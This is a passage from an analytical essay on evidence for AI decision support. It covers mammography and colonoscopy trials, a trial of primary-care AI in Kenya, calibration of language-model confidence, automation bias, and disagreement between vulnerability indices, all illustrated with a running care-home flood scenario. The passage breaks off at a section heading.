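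*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. These figures alone could mislead, since radiologists might have found more slow-growing cancers while missing dangerous ones. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

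Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did, but it did not show a fall. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls this difference non-significant.

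Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the interval afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced by then. Some would presumably have become dangerous later, but others may never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so the question remains open.

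In the breast-screening trial ScreenTrustCAD, an AI tool replaced one of two radiologists, and the number of cancers found was about the same (a ratio of 1.04). In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two studies with MASAI into an average ratio of 1.13 but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital can best estimate what AI would do for its own screening from the trial whose working arrangement most resembles its own.

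AI has also helped doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor must work out what might be wrong from a patient's whole story. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without the large language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so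 the model was hardly too weak to help. The physicians had access to better answers than they gave, which raises the question of how well people judge when to rely on a tool.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has helped clinicians with bounded detection tasks but not with such reasoning. That conclusion may be too simple, because *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit in another randomised trial, though for students in a single specialty.

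Results on written cases are also a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a clinic. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues observe in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) that evaluations of language models are typically retrospective and that relatively few use real patient information. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested AI Consult on real visits. The tool uses a language model to check clinicians' electronic notes as they work. In a quality-improvement study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the surveyed clinicians who had used it said it improved their care.

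A randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics then examined patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect. The paper reports that the trial found no safety problem and that any benefit is probably modest. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of clinical decisions improved.

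Decisions can improve without a detectable change in outcomes. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, which left little room for improvement. If the tool had prevented one failure in six, only about 16 fewer treatments would have failed among some 4,650 patients, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. A longer follow-up might also reveal benefits that don't appear within two weeks.

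The main results therefore measure different things:

| Evidence | What researchers measured | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI weather models** (SAPEA) | Accuracy of forecasts | Prediction |
| **GPT-4 trial** (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*) | Physicians' scores on written cases | Decision, on paper |
| **Colonoscopy trial** (Sánchez) | Growths found | Decision |
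| **Penda study** (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*) | Errors in real visits | Decision |
| **MASAI** (Gommers and colleagues) | Cancers found at screening and in the interval afterwards | Decision and intermediate outcome |
| **Kenyan trial** (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) | Treatment failure within 14 days | Outcome |

### Options that nobody had considered

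The manager's table originally had two rows. A tool could add a third by suggesting carrying the ground-floor residents upstairs, which would result in 1 expected death. At a flood probability of 20%, this option would cut her expected loss from 2 to 1, nearly as much as the imperfect flood forecast, which cuts it to 0.72. With both, she would move the residents upstairs after an alarm and otherwise leave them where they are, for an expected loss of $0.26 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.46$.

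A suggestion can also do harm. If carrying people upstairs looks as if it would cause 1 death but would really cause 3, because the staff have to use a narrow staircase in the dark, adopting the idea raises the expected loss from 2 deaths to 3. The number of suggestions a tool makes is therefore a poor measure of its value. Somebody has to check whether each one is feasible and estimate its consequences.

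There is little direct evidence on whether language models propose good options that a decision-maker had missed. In one encouraging case from the Kenyan clinics, a clinician named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness (Michigan Public, 2026). She said that without the tool she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication.

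That is a new option, and evidently a good one. But we can't tell from a single success how often the tool suggests something useful, or how often it sends a healthy child to a specialist. The trial's main outcome doesn't measure this either, because a treatment may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to whether the tool suggested it. The GPT-4 trial comes a little closer because its graders assessed the physicians' next diagnostic steps as well as their diagnoses, but its overall score doesn't separate a valuable new idea from a better explanation of an old one.

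In a more direct test, decision-makers would write down their options before consulting the model. Experts who didn't know where each option came from could then judge which were feasible and whether any of the model's additions were better than the best option on the original list. The time people spent rejecting bad options would also matter, particularly when a river is rising.

One reason to expect mixed results is that training language models on human feedback can limit the diversity of their output and align them too closely with what people prefer, according to research cited by SAPEA. In a crisis, the useful idea may be an unusual one, but a model's ten suggestions could all be versions of evacuating by bus. SAPEA also says that AI still can't reframe a problem when the initial approach fails, but it bases this on a theory of how people make sense of crises, not on tests of language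 models. The claim is plausible for a tool like Augur, which has five fixed recommendations, but much less certain for a language model that can propose anything.

### Rare events, changing data and new places

AI models do best with hazards that recur often in similar conditions, according to SAPEA. Severe crises are rare, so a model may have few examples to learn from. For instance, forty years of river readings might include only two floods that reached the road to a care home.

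Rarity also makes it hard to find out whether a tool is accurate. Suppose a tool gives a 2% flood probability on 50 separate nights and no flood follows. The chance of seeing no floods was 36% if the forecasts were right ($0.98^{50}$), and still 13% if the true probability was 4%, twice what the tool stated. Fifty nights without a flood therefore can't establish whether the manager should trust the figure. Comes and colleagues warn that models can be misleading about such low-probability events, especially when people trust them blindly and have no time to examine their assumptions.

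AI can sometimes help predict unprecedented events. SAPEA mentions progress in predicting "grey swan" tropical cyclones, which are very rare but to some extent predictable. It recommends building physical knowledge into AI models and combining them with conventional models, which often extrapolate better to events unlike those in the record. If an AI model and a physical model both give the manager a flood probability above 20%, she has a stronger case for evacuating than if she had only one of those results. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both models depend on the same faulty river gauge.

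Patterns in the data can also change, so that a model learns relationships that no longer hold. Climate change and responses to crises can both cause this. For example, if care homes start evacuating whenever they receive a warning, later records will show few deaths after warnings. A model trained on those records might underestimate how dangerous it is to stay. SAPEA adds that models tend to be overconfident when the data have shifted, which is when users most need to know that something is wrong.

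Sometimes the tool changes instead. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its screening software. In the retrospective cohort study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks like an improvement for cancers found at screening, but a score of 10 no longer means quite the same thing as in the trial, so a rule that sends only those scans to two radiologists may work differently.

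Moving a tool to a new place can cause similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from five British screening services. The system identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the incoming data differed enough that they needed to recalibrate its thresholds. Both stages tested the system's predictions, and the live stage revealed this problem before any patient's treatment depended on the tool.

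Hospitals don't always find such problems before they start using a tool. Sánchez reports that a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was already in use when outside researchers tested it. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that for a random pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

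Even a well-tested tool in a familiar place mostly estimates risks for groups. Alli and colleagues give the example of smokers, 14% of whom develop lung cancer by the age of 80, but that figure doesn't show whether a particular 65-year-old smoker will. AI tools may reduce this uncertainty by adding data about the person's genes, lifestyle and environment, but Alli and colleagues don't expect them to eliminate it. The 2 expected deaths from evacuation are also a group estimate. A tool could divide the residents into higher and lower risk, which might help the manager decide who needs an ambulance, but she still wouldn't know which residents would die.

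### When no outcome can settle the question

Disaster agencies decide who gets help using some assessments that cannot be tested the way a rain forecast can be checked against the weather. In *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings*, Savelberg, Casali and colleagues (2025) compared two popular ways of measuring how vulnerable communities are to disasters. They applied both to the 351 communes of Burkina Faso, a country facing floods, droughts and armed conflict, where the number of displaced people rose from 50,000 in January 2019 to 1.8 million in December 2022.

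Both methods started from the same 22 indicators for 2020. INFORM, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed, groups indicators according to a theory of vulnerability and averages them with equal weights. The Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that combines related indicators into fewer components while keeping most of the variation in the data. Here it produced 15 components that accounted for 90% of the variation. SoVI derives its structure from the data, as many AI tools do, although neither method is AI in the modern sense.

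The same data can produce opposite rankings under different weights. Suppose commune A scores 9 for displacement and 2 for dependence on aid, while commune B scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, A ranks as more vulnerable, by 5.5 to 5. If displacement counts for 30% and aid dependence for 70%, B ranks as more vulnerable, by 5.8 to 4.1.

In Burkina Faso, the two methods, SoVI and INFORM, ranked communes very differently. SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes were concentrated in three regions and often had many displaced people, along with conflict, climate hazards and malnutrition. INFORM's ten were spread across the country, and inequality, dependence on aid and other vulnerable groups contributed more to their scores. Some communes ranked among the 20 most vulnerable under one method but between 225th and 330th under the other.

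SAPEA says that many of the most vulnerable communes became the least vulnerable, and vice versa. Savelberg and colleagues are more cautious and report no consistent pattern in how the rankings changed. They also report that 75% of communes moved by more than 100 places. If the two rankings were unrelated, only about 51% would be expected to move that far, and even an exact reversal would move only 71%. The 75% figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the absence of a pattern and needs checking, but the extreme cases show serious disagreement between the rankings even without it.

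Nobody could determine which ranking was better because there was no independent measurement of vulnerability to compare them with. Deaths are a poor substitute because they also depend on where disasters strike, so a fragile commune that escaped the floods would look safe. The comparison did not measure decisions or outcomes, so it shows that the choice of method could change which communities receive aid, but not that any agency sent aid to the wrong place. It also covers only one country, and Savelberg and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might be less extreme somewhere more stable.

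The case also weakens Alli and colleagues' claim that AI tools are "data-driven rather than assumption-driven". The data determined SoVI's components, but people still chose the indicators and had to judge whether each component made a commune more or less vulnerable. The original index treated migrants as less resilient, but later evidence suggests that they may be highly resilient. Savelberg and colleagues argue that automating the weights can hide such choices, including value judgments, from the people who use the results.

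The care home could face the same problem if two tools ranked its residents by "vulnerability" to decide who boards the first bus. One might give priority to people who would be in most danger if they stayed, and the other to people most likely to die during the move. A resident with severe heart failure could be near the top of both lists, even though the danger of staying is a reason to move them and the danger of the journey is a reason not to. Savelberg and colleagues recommend comparing several methods before allocating scarce resources. The manager could do that in a few minutes, and a nurse could then check any resident whose rank changed sharply before the bus arrived.

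## Can people tell when to rely on an AI tool?

A tool that makes a manager less uncertain about the river also introduces uncertainty about the tool itself. Hansson calls this uncertainty of reliance. Suppose the tool puts the chance of a flood at 12%. That is below her 20% threshold for evacuating, so she keeps the residents where they are. But if floods follow such forecasts 24% of the time, she should have evacuated. She can't discover this by studying the forecast more closely, so she needs to know how earlier forecasts turned out or have some other reason to trust this one.

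### Measuring calibration

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the nights to which it gives a 70% chance of flooding, about 70% should bring a flood. To check this, a researcher groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts the floods in each group. A common summary measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

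$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Take 100 nights, 20 of them with floods, and three invented tools:

| Tool | Forecasts | Floods that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20% on all 100 nights | 20 | 0.160 |
| **B** | 80% on 20 nights, 5% on the other 80 | 16 and 4 | 0.070 |
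| **C** | 100% on the same 20 nights, 40% on the other 80 | 16 and 4 | 0.176 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated but useless to the manager, because it never distinguishes one night from another. Tool B is also perfectly calibrated, and it picks out the dangerous nights. Tool C picks out the same nights as B, but if the manager believed its figures she would evacuate on all 100 nights, since even the lower figure is above her 20% threshold.

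Sensitivity is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With enough past records, an engineer can convert tool C's confidence levels from 100% to 80% and from 40% to 5%, making it equivalent to tool B. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) notes that such recalibration takes little computing power and can be added to clinical systems already in use. Recalibration cannot fix a tool that gives the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

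### Stated confidence in language models

People often ask a language model how sure it is and take the answer as a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline of random guessing with honest confidence. This can happen to a fairly accurate model because the score heavily penalizes overconfidence. On questions with four options, a guesser who always states 25% confidence scores 0.19 (lower is better), while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% scores 0.30.

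Some models' stated confidence barely varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Larger models can have a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mainly reflected which model the user had asked.

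Servajean and Servajean obtained better results with three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. After each judgment they gave a confidence rating. A model that does badly at the task itself has less information with which to rate its answers, so Servajean and Servajean used a measure that allows for this:

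$$M_{ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

The ratio's denominator, $d'$, measures how well the model's answers separate the two categories. Its numerator is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the available information. All three models scored below 1 on every task, but always above 0.5 and sometimes close to 1. The models also gave an answer less readily when the prompt described a mistake in that answer as risky.

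The ratios varied between tasks, so a user can't assume that a model's confidence is equally informative for every kind of question. This may partly explain why the age-judging results were so much worse.

Part of the problem seems to be how developers train models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research by Xie and colleagues which found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, whereas training that optimises a reward produces overconfidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a signal of how likely its answer is to be right, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal substantially reduced calibration error in every model the researchers evaluated. A care-home manager who sees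 only the text on her screen can't make this adjustment herself, but a developer could build it into the product.

### How people respond to uncertain advice

Even an honest figure helps only if people respond to it sensibly. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, studied this in two online experiments on property prices, each with 80 participants in the United States. A participant first estimated a price, then saw the AI's advice as a range and could revise the estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the "weight of advice":

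$$WOA = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The researchers took the midpoint of the range as the AI's estimate. Someone who moves from $200,000 to $250,000 after seeing a range centred on $300,000 gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to its estimate.

In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the AI's uncertainty came from chance, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had to pass a comprehension test before pricing 12 houses. Participants relied less on the advice as the range widened, but the source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance appeared to fall faster when the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, though this trend was not statistically significant either (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion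 overstates this trend by presenting it as a finding.

In the second experiment, participants priced 16 apartments. One group saw only a range, while the other also saw a label from "very low" to "very high" for each source of uncertainty. The average weight participants gave the advice was 0.48 without the labels and 0.45 with them, which again was not a significant difference. Within the labelled group, higher uncertainty from either source reduced reliance by a similar amount. The average weight was 0.88 when both labels were "very low". When both were "very high", it was 0.18, and participants ignored the advice completely in at least half of cases.

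The distinction should still matter to someone who can act on it. In medicine, as Hekler and Buettner point out, missing knowledge is a reason to get more data or a second opinion, while chance is a reason to manage the risk. But the participants who priced houses could not get more information. A wide range was equally unhelpful to them whatever its cause, so it may have been reasonable for them to treat both kinds of uncertainty alike.

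More worryingly, participants moved much less towards the AI's midpoint if their own first estimate was already inside the AI's range. A wider range is more likely to contain that estimate, so very uncertain advice can look like confirmation. A manager who believes the chance of a flood is 15% might be reassured by a forecast of "between 5% and 60%", although most of that range is above her threshold.

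Both experiments used simulated advice. Holstein and colleagues measured how far people followed it, but not whether their estimates improved. Their participants had little to lose by being wrong, unlike a doctor or a care-home manager.

The evidence on clinicians is thinner. In a perspective article rather than a trial, Hekler and Buettner cite studies in which clinicians often struggled to interpret displays of uncertainty and sometimes ignored them when making decisions. They blame time pressure, the mental effort of handling probabilities, and the displays themselves. Most clinical systems combine chance and missing knowledge in a single score, and heatmaps meant to highlight ambiguous parts of a scan often highlight gaps in the model's training instead. A doctor may then mistake a weakness of the tool for a medically difficult case.

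In their other example, one physician finds a confidence score of 0.7 reliable enough while another finds it too low. This is less clearly a mistake, because both physicians may have read the score correctly but weighed the risks differently, like the two doctors who disagreed about steroids. To tell a misreading from a difference in values, researchers would have to ask clinicians both what they think a score means and what they would do about it.

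### Automation bias and joint performance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm sounded. For example, a manager might ignore water in the car park because the forecast gives only a 5% chance of flooding. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a tool that would have helped, sometimes after seeing it make one error. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial may have relied on the model too little, since the model scored much higher alone than they did with its help.

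Some arithmetic shows why people often fail to get the best out of a tool. Suppose the manager answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the tool answers 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 59.5% of questions ($0.7 \times 0.85$), both are wrong on 4.5%, and they disagree on the remaining 36%. If she always chose the right answer when they disagreed, she would reach 95.5%. If she tossed a coin instead, she would get 77.5%, which is better than she does alone but worse than the tool. To beat the tool, she has to choose the right answer in more than about 71% of disagreements.

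*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place, reports in a press release that combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed potential on creative ones. It also reports that combinations were more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

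These experiments predate current models, and they don't show that AI makes people worse at decisions. In the example, the joint score of 77.5% is below the tool's 85% but above the manager's 70%. Hekler and Buettner argue that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That is the right comparison for a clinic that has to keep a doctor in charge. Comparing the pair with the tool alone measures how much accuracy the clinic loses or gains by involving the doctor.

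Most newer trials in clinics make the comparison Hekler and Buettner recommend. The Kenyan trial, for instance, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, so it can't show whether clinicians using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

A newer laboratory experiment does include the tool's own accuracy. In Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, 104 participants answered customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, they chose from eight prepared replies, shown in an order presented as an AI's ranking. The top-ranked reply was right for eight of the ten emails. The published counts imply that participants chose correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 80% for the tool, because they caught many of its errors. But whenever the first reply was wrong, the right one was ranked second, which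 wouldn't always happen with a real tool. The paper gives no scores for people answering the same emails without AI, so we don't know whether the ranking helped.

### False certainty and good reasons to act

In *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, Tretter worries that politicians will come to see AI forecasts as certain. During the pandemic, a new variant or an unexpectedly good vaccine could have overturned any prediction. He accepts that every source of advice leaves some uncertainty, but is concerned that with AI it often goes undisclosed or unnoticed because the tools have a reputation for being reliable. Even a sceptical minister may see no alternative to following the tool's advice, since nobody else seems able to do better and the minister could be blamed for rejecting it.

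Tretter's argument is conceptual, and he did not measure what politicians believe. The property experiments support only part of it. Participants were willing to discount advice when they could see that it was uncertain, which suggests that disclosure helps. But they followed advice closely when it gave a narrow range. If a language model's answers come with a stated confidence of 95% but are right 70% of the time, people who respond sensibly to the stated figure will rely on them too much.

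Some philosophers object to reading such figures as probabilities. If an image-recognition tool returns "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis" for a chest X-ray, a doctor might conclude that the patient most likely has pneumonia and treat them for it. According to the objection, the figure doesn't even show that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. Training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels that people gave to a set of images. The system may rely on any feature that images with the same label share, such as the snow behind wolves. The 85% therefore measures how closely the X-ray resembles images labelled as pneumonia. It doesn't mean that 85 of 100 similar patients had pneumonia, because the training images need not be a representative sample of patients. On this view, the output shows at most how possible a diagnosis is, and a doctor needs independent evidence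 before acting on it.

The objection is a good reason not to trust a raw score, but it is less of a problem once someone has tested the tool on the relevant patients. If a hospital finds that 170 of the last 200 patients with pneumonia scores of about 85% had pneumonia, its doctors can use that frequency, however the system produced the score. Critics add that a representative sample would not be enough, because illnesses are not clearly separate events. A patient can have cancer and pneumonia at once, so a list of scores that adds up to 100% is misleading, but a hospital can check the scores for each illness separately.

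Even if a tool's probabilities are well calibrated, it may not be right to treat a patient for pneumonia just because pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. A 10% chance of cancer may justify another scan, and a 30% chance of flooding justifies ordering evacuation buses, even though neither outcome is likely. A tool's output is a good reason to act when its record on similar cases supports the probability it gives and the action makes sense given what is at stake.

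An AI tool also has to answer the right question. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker caught in a storm who asks a tool which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified but didn't lead to a good decision. Similarly, a manager could rightly trust a forecast of no flooding on a night when the real danger is a power cut.

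Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply too widely the idea that people should match their trust in a tool to its trustworthiness. They say the idea assumes a well-defined problem with a correct answer that someone can establish. They also point out that relying on a tool means delegating to it, and that people have other strategies, such as following a rule they chose in advance or proceeding in small steps. For example, the manager might move the ten residents who would be hardest to rescue and then reassess, whether or not she trusts the forecast.

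### Can better displays, training or abstention help?

Designers could respond to these problems by displaying uncertainty more clearly, to help people rely on tools appropriately. Experiments summarised by Holstein and colleagues give mixed results. In one, showing a language model's uncertainty made participants rely on it less and perform better. In another, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't significantly improve their performance. Programmers worked more efficiently when a display highlighted the parts of AI-written code that were likely to be wrong, but not when it highlighted the parts the model had been least likely to generate.

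The format matters too, though not in a predictable way. In the email experiment, Markus and colleagues showed one group the AI's confidence as decimal numbers and the other as traffic lights. The interesting cases are the two emails for which the AI's top suggestion was wrong:

| AI's scores (wrong reply, right reply) | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
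| **0.50, 0.24** | Yellow, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| **0.57, 0.43** | Yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

In the first case, people may have avoided the right reply because the lights marked it red. In the second, two yellow lights signalled that people should choose for themselves, while the numbers still favoured the wrong reply. Two emails are too few to establish either explanation, especially since one may have been harder than the other. Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes users slow down and think before they accept advice. Markus and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance, but that people find it more demanding and less pleasant.

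Training is a second possibility, but participants in the property experiments responded to both sources of uncertainty in the same way even after a tutorial and a test. Explaining a concept may not be enough if people never see what follows from it. Doctors also often lack the evidence that good training would need. Hekler and Buettner report that of 521 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial.

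A tool can also abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Plans to pass low-confidence cases to a person rely on this, and they usually assume that the person will then decide as if there were no tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption with clinicians who judged several possible findings, some of which the AI left blank. Abstention reduced the harm from wrong AI advice overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. The blanks themselves seemed to affect their judgment, possibly because a clinician who sees some findings listed takes a missing one to be absent.

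Abstention negatively influenced clinicians who were new to AI but not those with experience of it. This gives some support to training, and the researchers suggest that participants may have needed more practice with the tool. But the clinicians were not assigned to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The care home should train staff not to read a missing forecast as a forecast of no flood. If the tool returns nothing, the manager should go back to the probability she would have used without it, which may well be above 20%.

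## Can an AI tool settle which actions are acceptable?

Suppose the flood probability is 30% and the manager orders an evacuation, but a resident named Ruth refuses to leave. She knows the river may reach the ground floor and would rather risk staying in her room. May the staff put her on a bus anyway?

A forecasting tool can work out Ruth's risk of dying. If she faces the average risk, she has a 2% chance of dying on the journey and a 3% chance if she stays, because a flood has a 30% chance of happening and would kill 10 of the 100 residents ($0.3 \times 0.1$). Moving her by force would cut her risk by one percentage point. A better forecast could change that figure, but it couldn't show whether the staff may use force. To settle that, the manager has to find out which rules exist and what they mean for Ruth. If no rule covers the case, or two rules conflict, the manager also has to judge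 what is morally permissible.

### Finding and checking the rules

Finding the rules is mostly a search problem. A tool can search the county's emergency plan, the home's policies and Ruth's care record, then show the manager the relevant passages. Whether the plan contains a given sentence is a matter of fact, so she can easily catch an invented rule by checking the document, but an overlooked rule is harder to catch because she has no passage to look up.

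Once someone has written the rules as yes-or-no tests, software can also check each option against them. Let $A$ be the set of options and let $g_j(a) = 1$ if option $a$ complies with rule $j$. The permitted options are

$$A^* = \{a \in A : g_j(a) = 1 \text{ for every rule } j\}$$

The manager then looks for the smallest expected loss only within $A^*$. Treating a rule this way differs from adding a penalty to the loss, because a forbidden option stays excluded no matter how many lives it would save.

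Suppose the county has ordered everyone out of the building, the home's policy forbids moving a resident against her will if she understands the danger, and its licence forbids leaving a resident without a carer.

| Option | County order | Home's policy | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move everyone, including Ruth** | Complies | Breaks | Complies |
| **Leave Ruth alone** | Breaks | Complies | Breaks |
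| **Leave Ruth with a nurse** | Breaks | Complies | Complies |

Every option breaks at least one rule, so $A^*$ is empty. A tool that reports this is already useful, because the manager might otherwise not learn of the conflict until the inquiry. The tool might also find a legal provision that ranks a county order above a private policy, or propose a new option that complies with every rule, such as a taxi to Ruth's niece if Ruth agrees to go.

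If there is no such provision or option, somebody has to decide which rule to set aside. Designers sometimes decide this in advance. Zikos and colleagues, for example, designed their clinical tool so that a mandatory protocol normally takes priority. That may be a sensible default for a hospital, but it is a judgment about how much authority protocols should have.

### Applying a rule to Ruth

The table also assumes that Ruth "understands the danger". She can explain what floods are and that people drown in them, but she insists that the water has never reached the road and never will.

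Elliott's *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* distinguishes technical from social uncertainty. Technical uncertainty comes from sources such as noisy or incomplete data and unpredictable models. Social uncertainty arises where people have to interpret something, where several norms apply, or where someone has discretion to choose among answers that the rules leave open. Ruth's case involves both. An infection may have confused her tonight, and a nurse could test for that. Further tests won't answer the social question of how well she must understand the danger before the staff have to respect her refusal.

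Researchers have developed methods for handling technical uncertainty mainly for problems with a right answer. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) mostly covers settings where every data sample has a true value that the model's output can be checked against. A developer could do something similar for refusals by training a tool on a thousand past cases, using the staff's decision in each case as the "true value". If staff had been quicker to override residents who complained a lot, an accurate tool would recommend overriding Ruth for complaining.

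Elliott argues that some vagueness in law is deliberate, because it lets people adapt rules to changing norms and particular circumstances. A tool that returns one firm reading may remove this flexibility. His examples include *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), an American insurance case in which Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping. The answer did not affect the outcome. Elliott asked GPT-4 questions from this case and one other, varying the legal framing and the facts he emphasised. In his preliminary results, the model tended to apply the surface meaning of a rule and give little weight to context. It also occasionally gave different answers to the same prompt. He cites research by Posner and Saran, who judged the legal reasoning of language models closer to a law student's than to a judge's.

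Two cases and an older model are weak evidence about current tools. A literal reading also isn't always a fault. Ruth may be safer in a home that applies its policy to the letter than under a manager who decides at midnight that the policy's real purpose is to save lives. Discretion lets staff respond to her circumstances, but it also lets two managers treat the same resident differently for no good reason. Elliott argues more convincingly that technical performance alone can't determine how much variation to allow. If the tool tends to give the literal reading and the manager doesn't know that, she may never consider whether it is the right one for Ruth.

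### When the rules run out

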